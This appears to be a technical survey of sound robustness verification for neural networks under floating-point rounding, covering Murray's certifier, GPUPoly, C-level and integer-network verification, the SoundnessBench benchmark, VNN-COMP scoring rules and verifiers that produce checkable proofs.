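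This bound holds for every order of addition. For 2²⁴ plus nine ones, the sum that revealed the flaw in the zonotope verifiers, it allows an error of just over 10. A machine that starts with 2²⁴ makes an error of 9. The bound also includes the full size of large terms even if they cancel, so an adversary cannot hide the rounding errors they cause.

The certifier then moves through the network with two numbers per layer. The first, r, is an upper limit on the Euclidean length of the exact vector of neuron values. The second, Δ, is an upper limit on the distance between that vector and the one the deployed network computes. For a ReLU layer with weights W, biases b and n inputs, the new values are

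r′ = ‖W‖·r + ‖b‖

Δ′ ≈ ‖W‖·Δ + (n + 1)·u·‖|W|‖·r + u·‖b‖,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm and the approximation leaves out terms that are negligible in 32-bit arithmetic. The term ‖W‖·Δ passes on the deviation from earlier layers, and the rest is new rounding error. The norm of |W|, the matrix of absolute values, appears because rounding errors need not cancel when the terms do. At the input, r is ‖x‖ + ε and Δ is 0, because the deployed network receives numbers that its format can represent.

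Suppose every layer has 128 inputs and no biases, with ‖W‖ = 1, ‖|W|‖ = 4 and r = 10 at the input. Each layer adds about 0.0003 to the deviation, which comes to 0.0025 after eight layers. If ‖W‖ is 2 instead, each layer doubles both r and the deviation inherited from earlier layers, and the total after eight layers is about 0.3.

These error bounds fail if a result overflows, that is, exceeds the largest number in the format and becomes infinite. That limit is about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in 32-bit arithmetic but only 65,504 in float16. The certifier therefore checks that no product or sum in a layer can overflow before it calculates Δ for that layer. The check uses the previous layer's r + Δ, which bounds the length of the computed vector. Each check relies only on bounds from earlier layers, so the argument is not circular.

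In the last layer, each score rounds separately, so the errors in two scores can push the margin in the same direction. Adding them gives the limit on the margin's error. The certifier computes this limit twice, as E₀ for the input x and as E₁ for all inputs within ε of x. It certifies x if, for every competing class,

computed margin at x > L·ε + E₀ + E₁.

Subtracting E₀ from the computed margin at x gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x. Subtracting L·ε from that bound gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any other input within ε of x. Subtracting E₁ as well gives a lower bound on the margin that the deployed network computes at that input.

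### Tightening the bound with a 64-bit run

The calculation assumes the worst case at every layer, so its bound can be far larger than the actual error. Before deployment, a user can also run the network on x in 64-bit arithmetic, where even the worst-case error is negligible. The measured distance between the 32-bit and 64-bit values in the last hidden layer, plus the worst-case error of the 64-bit run, is a sound upper bound on the deviation at x and replaces the calculated Δ in E₀.

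The 64-bit run also gives the actual lengths of the vectors of neuron values, which are often much smaller than r. To cover the other inputs within ε, the certifier adds to each length the most that an input change of size ε can change that layer's vector. This gives a smaller r and therefore a smaller E₁.

The certificate is not limited to the machine that made the measurements. They only establish facts about the real-number network, and E₁ still covers every order of addition on the deployed network.

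### What soundness costs

Murray tested six fully connected ReLU networks. HIGGS is a particle physics task with 28 measurements per collision, and the two EMNIST tasks involve recognising handwritten characters from 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that the certifier proved robust, whether or not the network classified them correctly.

| Network | Real arithmetic | 32-bit, calculated bound | 32-bit, with 64-bit run |
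|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

On five of the networks, soundness for the deployed network brings a loss of 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points, and the 64-bit run reduces this loss. On CIFAR-10 the loss is 27.2 points, or 13.2 with the 64-bit run. Verified robust accuracy there falls from 35.95 to 16.96 percent, or to 27.52 percent with the 64-bit run.

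The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.2 points, so the network's design does not explain the CIFAR-10 result. Murray attributes the difference to the size of the inputs relative to the certified radius, ε. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while the margin the ordinary certificate requires, L·ε, grows with ε. The average input length plus ε is 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for EMNIST. On average, the rounding terms are 1.09 times L·ε for CIFAR-10 but only 0.08 times L·ε for EMNIST.

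The rounding terms differ 14-fold while the relative input sizes differ only six-fold, so something else probably contributes. One possible factor is the length of the first layer's sums, which have 3,072 terms for CIFAR-10 and 784 for EMNIST. CIFAR-10 is also hard to certify even without rounding. Attacks showed that at least 33.4 percent of its test images were not robust, and the real-arithmetic certifier left another 20.5 percent undecided.

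The loss is larger for wider networks. When Murray increased the hidden layers of a HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points, though it was at most 1.4 in the 64-bit run.

The certifier approved exactly the same inputs in 64-bit arithmetic as in real arithmetic, but it approved none in 16-bit arithmetic. For float16, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻¹¹, so n·u is 1.5 for a sum of 3,072 terms, and the bound allows an error more than three times the sum of the terms' absolute values. The program rejects such a layer.

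The certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted with a counterexample. It certified nothing at the standard radii on the networks whose weights he had altered to amplify rounding errors. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after spending a few seconds to a few minutes per network bounding the spectral norms. Computing those norms in exact fractions had taken tens of hours for CIFAR-10. A proof assistant has checked the theory, but not the Python program that implements it.

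Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, study a less pessimistic bound. If each rounding error has mean zero regardless of the earlier errors, the errors partly cancel, and the factor n·u falls to a small multiple of √n·u with high probability. For 3,072 terms, a bound that fails with a probability below one in 100,000 is about eleven times smaller than the worst-case bound. But ordinary rounding is deterministic and may not satisfy this assumption. In the sum of 2²⁴ and nine ones, for example, all nine errors have the same sign. The assumption does hold for stochastic rounding, in which the machine rounds up or down at random with suitable probabilities. Even then, the analysis covers one input at a time, whereas a certificate has to cover a whole region, so the analysis is better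 suited to choosing a number format than to proving robustness.

### Charging for every product

GPUPoly, a component of ETH Zürich's verifier ERAN, computes DeepPoly's linear bounds on graphics processors. It uses intervals and rounds them outward to cover the verifier's own rounding errors. To cover the network's rounding errors as well, it moves both ends of every product outward by one step of the number format.

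Because of the size of that step, an analysis in 64-bit arithmetic covers a 64-bit network, and one in 32-bit arithmetic covers a 32-bit network. On four of Murray's five image networks, the 32-bit analysis certified almost nothing because its intervals became too wide. For a more useful comparison, Murray modified the 64-bit analysis to allow for a 32-bit rounding error in each product. The table shows verified robust accuracy in percent, using the 64-bit run for Murray's certifier.

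| Network | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, modified for 32-bit | GPUPoly, original 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

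These figures are not directly comparable because the two tools certified different sets of perturbations. Murray's certificates cover every change with a Euclidean length of up to ε. GPUPoly works with boxes, so he let each of the n pixel values change by up to ε/√n, which gives a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, the ball allows a single pixel to change by 0.3 but the box allows only 0.0107, so GPUPoly had an easier task. The modified version of GPUPoly also ignores the 32-bit rounding of additions, so it is not sound and may certify too much. But the training method for all five networks keeps Lipschitz constants small, which favours Murray's certifier.

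Comparing each tool with its own result in real arithmetic is fairer. Murray's certifier keeps 77 percent of its verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and at least 98 percent on the other networks. The modified GPUPoly keeps 99.6 percent on MNIST, but between 1.3 and 70 percent elsewhere. Murray's method adds a single error term to the margin, and that term grows with the layers' spectral norms. GPUPoly widens every product, and the effects accumulate with the network's depth and width. For 64-bit networks, neither tool loses any verified robust accuracy.

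GPUPoly's developers say that its certificates hold for any order of addition, and Murray accepts this. There is some reason to doubt it, as the sum of 2²⁴ and nine ones shows. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number below 2²⁴ is only 1 smaller. If the analysis adds the ones first, its lower bound for the total is about 2²⁴ + 6, but a machine that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones one at a time returns 2²⁴.

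### Mixed-integer models of rounded networks

Complete verifiers can also account for the network's rounding. *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents FMIPVerify, which replaces floating-point operations with intervals of real numbers that contain their results, then encodes the interval network as a mixed-integer linear program. The intervals can also contain values that the deployed network never computes, so even a complete search of this program can raise a false alarm about that network. The certificates hold regardless of the order of addition only if the intervals are wide enough for every order.

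Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. They tested it on MNIST and Fashion MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. Like MIPVerify, FMIPVerify could still issue false certificates if its solver works with tolerances.

### Verifying the program

A verifier can reason about the program that runs the network instead of bounding the rounding errors. Software verifiers do this for C code, following each floating-point operation bit by bit. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight of these verifiers on 912 programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They established in advance which properties were true, in some cases by trying every possible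 32-bit input.

One of their examples is SoftSign, an activation function defined as x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, which is the third representable number above 15. Just above 16, representable numbers are twice as far apart, so adding 1 to the larger input gives an exact sum halfway between two of them, and the machine rounds it up. This increases the denominator enough to make the quotient fall. A verifier that treats SoftSign as a function on the real numbers would prove that it never decreases, even though the program's output can.

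With 15 minutes per program, the eight verifiers produced these results in a total of 7,296 runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 793 |
| False alarm | 215 |
| False certificate | 10 |
| Undecided | 6,278 |

All ten false certificates came from one tool, PeSCo. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Newer versions of ESBMC did not improve steadily. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct and none wrong.

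Size is the main obstacle. The average verifier solved 42 percent of the problems about single layers but only 3 percent of those about networks of 64 to 512 neurons trained to control vehicles and other systems. On programs that implement small Lipschitz networks, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems, ten of which involved the smallest networks, with layers four neurons wide.

Functions such as the exponential cause a separate problem, because the C language does not specify their results exactly. A proof about a network with tanh activations therefore depends on the math library the program uses. When Manino and colleagues added the source code of one such library, MUSL, to the programs, CBMC and Pinaka made far fewer mistakes and gave almost as many correct verdicts as before. But ESBMC solved fewer problems, and most of the verdicts from CPAChecker and PeSCo were wrong.

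The team also translated networks from the neural network verification competition into C. Of 208 properties with known counterexamples, 206 still had a working counterexample in the C program. Real-number counterexamples therefore usually survive 32-bit rounding, at least on these small networks. Certificates may not survive as often, because a single rounding error anywhere in the region can make a certificate false.

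### Networks that use only integers

A designer can also choose a fixed-point network, whose arithmetic is easy to describe exactly. It stores each number as an integer with a fixed scale. With a scale of 1/256, for example, the integer 77 stands for about 0.3. Integer addition gives the same result in any order unless an intermediate result exceeds the available range, so a fixed-point network avoids the main source of differences between machines.

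Rounding still occurs when the network returns to its original scale after a multiplication. If the sum of the products is an integer s, the network might divide it by 256 and round down to an integer q. This step satisfies

256·q ≤ s ≤ 256·q + 255,

and no other integer q does. A mixed-integer program can include this step exactly, so it can describe the deployed network without any approximation. Mistry, Saha and Biswas, in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, built a bit-precise encoding for processors that support only integer arithmetic. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, verify networks that PyTorch has converted to low-precision integers, and use gradient-based search and bound propagation to save time.

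Verification is still hard with an exact description, because every rounding step in the encoding needs an integer variable, even where the ReLU needs none. Converting a network to integers also creates a different network that may classify some inputs differently, so a certificate for the floating-point version does not apply to the integer version. Many large language models store their weights as small integers but still do the arithmetic in floating point, so they gain none of this exactness.

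### Which assumptions fail on accelerators

Each of these certificates depends on a description of how the deployed network computes:

| Method | Order of addition | Other assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Murray's certifier | Any | Each operation rounds to the nearest number in one known format. Activation functions add no rounding error. |
| GPUPoly | Any, according to its developers | The network uses the same format as the analysis. |
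| C verification | The order in the code | The compiler preserves the operations. The mathematical library matches the verifier's model of it. |
| Integer networks | Any, if nothing overflows | The verifier uses the deployed rule for rounding and rescaling. |

The order of addition is the hardest of these to control on a GPU. Verifying the C code would require the exact code and compiler settings for the GPU's own software. A file in ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks, is not enough because ONNX does not specify the order.

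Szász (2026) announces two verifiers designed for this problem, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of slides from a project with the car-parts manufacturer Continental. According to the slides, only these verifiers can bound the backdoors that respond to precision or to the order of addition. The team was still preparing a paper in February 2026. The slides do not describe the algorithm, the size of the networks or the share of ordinary inputs certified, so it is too early to tell how the verifiers compare with Murray's certifier.

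Many processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one fused operation that rounds only once. This should not break Murray's bound, which already allows for separate roundings, but he says his theory does not yet cover fused operators. Other optimizations are more serious. Winograd convolution first combines inputs and weights into new numbers, so its errors are not those of an ordinary weighted sum, and the bound does not apply. Some GPUs can also shorten 32-bit inputs before multiplying them. This makes u much larger than 2⁻²⁴, so a certificate that assumes 2⁻²⁴ may be false.

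Another common departure from the standard is to save time by replacing results closer to zero than about 10⁻³⁸ with zero. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic and offers no supported way to switch it off. He shows that slightly larger error terms cover arithmetic with or without this replacement, and the increase is far too small to affect 32-bit certificates. The proof assistant has not checked this extension.

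The standard description overestimates the rounding error on some accelerators, which multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products in 32-bit arithmetic, which can represent each product exactly. For a sum of 3,072 terms, the relative error factor is then about 0.0002, plus 0.0005 for rounding the result back to float16, compared with n·u = 1.5 if every addition rounds to 16 bits. Researchers have already analysed the errors of this kind of arithmetic, and Murray proposes adding it to his certifier, which might then certify 16-bit networks.

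## How verifiers are tested, and what the competitions found

Even when a verification method has been proved sound, the program that implements it can contain mistakes, so developers test verifiers like other software, by running them on problems and checking the answers. Checking is difficult for the hardest problems because nobody knows the right answers.

### Why false certificates stay hidden

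Showing that a certificate is false requires a counterexample. For many false properties, one is easy to find. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random input in D, repeatedly moves it in the direction that lowers f, and projects it back onto D whenever it leaves.

But most verifiers run an attack like this before they start a proof. If it succeeds, they report the counterexample and may never run the code that computes bounds. An error in that code therefore leads to a false certificate mainly when the property is false and the attack has failed. In those cases, other people's attacks usually fail too.

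*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts a case from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, the annual competition. The α,β-CROWN team had proposed a benchmark of small vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to images. To keep it challenging, they removed every image for which PGD found a counterexample in 1,000 attempts, and every image that a simple verifier could easily certify. Marabou reported that it had proved all the remaining properties, and no participant found a counterexample that would have contradicted it. The result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in the way Marabou used an external solver.

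The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool called ACT certified all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, certified 123. Nobody has shown that any of ACT's certificates is false, and its method may suit these networks. But on CIFAR-100, another set of 200 image properties, ACT certified only 35, while α,β-CROWN certified 127. Since no tool found a counterexample on the transformer benchmark, the competition results don't show whether ACT performed better there or issued false certificates.

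### Planting counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues solved this by training networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. Their benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains 26 small networks of nine designs, including convolutional networks, fully connected networks and vision transformers. The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with random labels, because the benchmark is meant to expose bugs, not to imitate a real task.

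For each network, the team picked 20 inputs and planted a counterexample near ten of them. Each planted point differs from the original input by 98 to 100 percent of ε in every coordinate, which puts it close to a corner of D. The other ten have no planted counterexample, so a developer cannot assume that every "proved" is wrong.

The training loss has two parts. One part raises the score of a chosen wrong class at the planted point until it exceeds the correct class's score by 0.01. Without this limit, attacks find the misclassified region more easily. The other part is adversarial training, which removes every counterexample that PGD can find. These aims conflict, and training on only the newest attack tends to undo earlier progress, so training uses the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. In a test on four settings, using only the last one or ten rounds produced no hidden counterexamples.

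Finally, the team attacked the finished networks with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each with 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a second set of attacks. Of the 260 planted counterexamples, 206 survived. They lie in very small regions. In the two networks the team measured, changing each coordinate by less than 0.001 was enough on average to restore the correct label.

### The bugs it found

The team tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 versions of Marabou, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. The table gives the number of false certificates on the five networks that exposed bugs. Where two numbers appear, the first is for splitting on ReLUs and the second for splitting on inputs.

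| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Average pooling, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Convolutional, tanh | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou issued no false certificates, but neither could process the transformers.

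α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute bounds with the same library, auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window across an image and replaces the values in it with their mean. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. If a window three pixels wide moves one pixel at a time, the windows overlap, and auto_LiRPA silently computed bounds for a different layer. Its developers have since fixed the bug with the help of Zhou and colleagues' test cases.

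Developers and competition organisers often check verifiers against each other. Two tools that share a library can agree on a false certificate because of the same bug, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown. Its developers suspect the interaction with part of Gurobi.

### What a clean result is worth

SoundnessBench can miss bugs, even large ones. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks. In one test, they made the verifiers shrink the input region and all the bounds inside the network. No false certificate appeared until the shrinkage reached 26 to 50 percent, depending on the network and tool. In another test, they made the verifiers skip randomly chosen cases during branch and bound. No false certificate appeared until the verifiers skipped 38 to 45 percent of the new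 cases at every step.

This is because the bounds are loose. Shrinking the region by just over 2 percent excludes the planted points, but the verifiers still could not prove the property on the smaller region. Loose bounds also kept CROWN from issuing false certificates on the darkened images of Jia and Rinard. A verifier that passes SoundnessBench probably has no gross error in the layers tested, but the benchmark is unlikely to reveal a rounding error of one part in ten million.

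Another way to get known answers is to build networks from logic problems. Edoardo Manino, one of the competition's organisers, generated 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of which have a solution, and encoded each one as a ReLU network, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. In the resulting benchmark, SAT-ReLU, a counterexample exists for a network exactly when its formula has a solution.

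α,β-CROWN answered all 100 correctly in 2026. Yet Tsao and Talbot, who ran it on nine of these problems with its attacks switched off, found that it issued false certificates. Both results can be right, because in the competition an attack may find the counterexample before the faulty step matters. To test whether a verifier's proofs are sound, it is therefore better to disable its attacks.

### How the competition scores answers

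The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool on computers that cost the same to rent. A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, an incorrect answer loses 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout earns zero. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points scores 100 and the others score proportionally less, with negative totals counted as zero.

The penalty for a wrong answer can decide who wins a benchmark. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN answered 59 of 60 properties correctly and one incorrectly, which gave it 440 points. Vibecheck answered 53, all correctly, and won with 530.

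When two tools disagree, the one that answered "violated" must supply a counterexample. The organisers run that input through the network themselves and ignore the output the tool reported. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that answered "proved" loses 150 points. If no tool supplies a valid one, "proved" counts as correct.

An undetected false certificate therefore scores as much as a true one. A tool raises its expected score by answering "proved" whenever the chance that another tool will refute the answer is below one in 16. That chance is small on a benchmark from which the organisers have removed every property with a known counterexample. The penalty thus gives little protection where false certificates are hardest to detect, although there is no evidence that any team exploits this.

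### Counting the errors

The competition reports include a table headed "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. It includes both false certificates, where a tool certifies a false property, and correct answers of "violated" submitted with a missing or invalid counterexample. The 2024 table lists 403 such results for Marabou, but the total alone is not enough to determine how many were false certificates.

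The 2026 figures for the main track show how misleading the totals can be:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on SafeNLP, the rest on many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on SafeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on SafeNLP, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT-ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on image distortions, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
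| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT-ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's developer says that a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples Agate submitted, and the results fit this explanation. SafeNLP contains 1,080 properties of small networks that classify sentences, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 662 of them. Agate received 661 penalties there and no credit for any counterexample. Most of its 955 errors were therefore probably correct verdicts with faulty evidence, which would make Agate far less dangerous to rely on than its error count implies.

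NeuralSAT's 86 errors on SafeNLP could be of either kind. They reduced its score on that benchmark from 89 to zero, which dropped it from third place to fourth.

### Counterexamples that almost work

In 2025, the organisers saw for the first time that some counterexamples violated the property on the computer that found them but not on the one that checked them, because the two rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice, once with zero tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by at most 10⁻⁶.

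The table gives both error counts for the main track. The last column is derived from the change in each tool's score between the two scorings and does not appear in the competition's own tables.

| Tool | Errors, zero tolerance | Errors, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Benchmark with the extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | SafeNLP |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | SoundnessBench |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 |
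| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | SoundnessBench |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | MetaRoom (indoor photographs) |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |

Each extra error is an "unsat" (proved) answer that counted as correct under zero tolerance. CORA, for example, went from 926 correct "unsat" answers to 908 and gained 18 errors. No tool's number of accepted counterexamples changed. So even under zero tolerance, a counterexample that only nearly worked apparently still scored 10 points, but could not refute another tool's "unsat".

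As a result, opposite answers to the same question could both count as correct. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had 200 properties. Under zero tolerance, NNV received credit for proving 190 of them and α,β-CROWN for refuting 29, so at least 19 were counted as both proved and violated. NNV won the benchmark. Its developers say that one of its methods, designed for larger networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflicts.

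SobolBox's total is simpler to explain, because the tool samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and answers "unsat" if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". On SafeNLP, it received credit for 795 proofs under zero tolerance, although α,β-CROWN had proved only 433 of the properties and submitted counterexamples to all the others. In 2026, SobolBox earned no credit for "unsat" answers on SafeNLP, and its errors in the main track fell to two.

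### "Unsat" on a benchmark of false properties

The 2025 results for SoundnessBench look contradictory. According to the benchmark's description, every property in that year's version is false, so an "unsat" answer probably indicates a bug, yet tools received credit for "unsat" answers. Kaulen and colleagues do not explain this, but the two scorings suggest a reason.

When the tolerance rose to 10⁻⁶, CORA's overall score fell by 32.6 points. Its scores on two benchmarks rose by a combined 3.5 points or so because the leading tools there lost points, so it must have lost about 36 points elsewhere. Eighteen correct answers are worth exactly 36 points on a benchmark where the best tool has 50, and the loss fits only SoundnessBench. By the same calculation, NeuralSAT's 12 extra errors were also on SoundnessBench.

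Most likely, α,β-CROWN submitted counterexamples to these properties that missed by less than 10⁻⁶ when the organisers checked them, so under zero tolerance the counterexamples could not refute the "unsat" answers. If all the properties really were false, then CORA and NeuralSAT issued 30 false certificates between them and earned 10 points for each. The scoring compared the tools with one another, although this benchmark's designers already knew the right answers. The organisers have since said they will consider using known answers where they exist.

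The 2026 version of SoundnessBench contains 60 properties and is no longer described as containing only false ones. Five tools each received credit for proving 14 properties, so it probably includes some true ones, as the original was designed to do. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, so the planted counterexamples may no longer be well hidden from the best tools.

### The 2026 rule

Neither of the 2025 scorings is satisfactory. Suppose the smallest value of f on D is 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the property is true, and an attack reports the input where f takes that value. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, this input counts as a counterexample, and a verifier that correctly answered "proved" loses 150 points. If the organisers penalised every near miss instead, tools would lose points for rounding differences they cannot control.

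For 2026, the organisers adopted a compromise. The submitted input must lie exactly within D. They then run the network on a CPU with a fixed version of the software, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any "proved".
- If the output misses by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample earns full points but refutes nothing.
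- Otherwise, the answer is incorrect and costs 150 points.

A near miss can no longer turn a correct proof into an error, but opposite answers can still both earn full points. This seems to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 properties. α,β-CROWN received credit for proving 34 and Vibecheck for refuting 17, so they must have disagreed on at least one property, and neither was penalised.

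A delta-decision procedure allows the same overlap between "unsat" and "delta-sat", but the overlap is safer there because "unsat" is always exact. In the competition, a false "unsat" can still earn points if the other tools find only near misses. Users of a delta-decision procedure also know that "delta-sat" refers to the weakened formula, while a competition tool returns only "sat".

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not solve the underlying problem. The organisers' run of the network also involves rounding, so using the same software each time makes the verdict repeatable but does not establish whether it holds for the real-number network.

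### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck came second in 2026, scoring 2,278.6 in the main track to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines established methods, including zonotopes, optimised linear bounds and MILP solving, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers describe as "maybe new". Bak is also one of the competition's organisers.

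Vibecheck does not appear in the table of incorrect results. The organisers accepted all 1,161 of its counterexamples in the main track, and no other tool refuted any of its 1,947 proofs. It also gave the right answer on all 100 SAT-ReLU problems, half of which have true properties and half false ones. These results are good evidence that AI can write a competitive verifier without obvious errors.

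Vibecheck's absence from the table is much weaker evidence that it is sound. PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v are also absent, and the last two include methods with only probabilistic guarantees, so an unsound tool can be absent too.

Most of Vibecheck's correct answers are also weak evidence that its proofs are sound. The informative cases are false properties for which its own attacks found no counterexample. On three benchmarks, α,β-CROWN found 22 more counterexamples than Vibecheck, which apparently left those properties undecided. Even if Vibecheck tried to prove all 22, a verifier that wrongly certified 13 percent of such properties would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no errors on them. Vibecheck also relies on Gurobi, whose tolerances can cause false certificates even when the rest of the program is carefully written.

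The same reservations apply to handwritten tools. Nobody noticed auto_LiRPA's pooling bug until somebody built a network that exposed it. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every "unsat" to come with a proof that a separate program could check.

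## Proofs that can be checked without trusting the verifier

A verifier can produce a proof of its verdict that is detailed enough for a separate program to check every step. The user then has to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier because it does not have to find the proof. The verifier can be large, heavily optimised and even buggy, because a faulty proof will not pass the check. Solvers for logic problems have long worked this way, and *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to neural networks.

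Running the reported input through the network is enough to check a "violated" verdict, but checking a "proved" verdict requires a proof that no counterexample exists, which may be very long. For ReLU networks, deciding that no counterexample exists is coNP-complete, so if every true property had a proof whose length grew only polynomially with the network's size, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

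### Multipliers that refute linear constraints

Consider two constraints, x + y ≥ 3 and 2x + 2y ≤ 5. To prove that no x and y satisfy both, first write them with zero on the right:

3 − x − y ≤ 0

2x + 2y − 5 ≤ 0

Adding 2 times the upper constraint to 1 times the lower one gives 1 ≤ 0, which is false. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the entire proof, called a Farkas certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a finite list of linear constraints has no solution. Multipliers for inequalities must not be negative, while those for equations may have either sign.

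The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If the verifier supplies 1 and 1 instead, the sum is x + y − 2 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects the proof. Bad multipliers can therefore cause a false alarm but not a false certificate, provided the checker's own arithmetic is right. Soundness requires only the simple fact that any solution of the constraints also satisfies their sum, not the difficult part of Farkas' lemma, which guarantees that multipliers exist.

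### A proof tree for a small network

ReLUs are not linear, so a proof about a network has to split into cases. Isac and colleagues use a network with two inputs, x₁ in [2, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1], which computes

b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁), b₂ = −2f₁, y = ReLU(b₂).

The property is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. To look for a counterexample, the verifier adds the constraint 0.25 ≤ y ≤ 0.5 and splits on the ReLUs. The resulting proof tree has three leaves, each with its own contradiction:

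- **The ReLU for f₁ is inactive.** Then b₁ ≤ 0. The equation b₁ − x₁ + x₂ = 0 cannot hold, because its left side is at most 0 − 2 + 1 = −1.
- **The ReLU for f₁ is active and the one for y is inactive.** Then y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 0.25.
- **Both are active.** Then f₁ = b₁ and b₂ ≥ 0. The equations x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −2f₁ − b₂ = 0 and b₁ − f₁ = 0, with multipliers −2, 1 and −2, add up to −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so this equation cannot hold either.

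The checker repeats these calculations. It also confirms that every split uses a ReLU from the network and that both of its cases appear in the tree. If the verifier skipped a case, the tree would be incomplete.

The limits on the variables make such proofs tolerant of small errors. Suppose rounding turned the multiplier −2 for the equation x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 into −2.001. The terms in b₁ would then leave 0.001·b₁ instead of cancelling. Since b₁ is at most 4, the left side would still be at most −4.002 + 2.001 + 0.004 = −1.997. A checker that evaluates the inexact multipliers exactly therefore still obtains a valid proof. If the property held by only a tiny margin, the same error could invalidate the proof.

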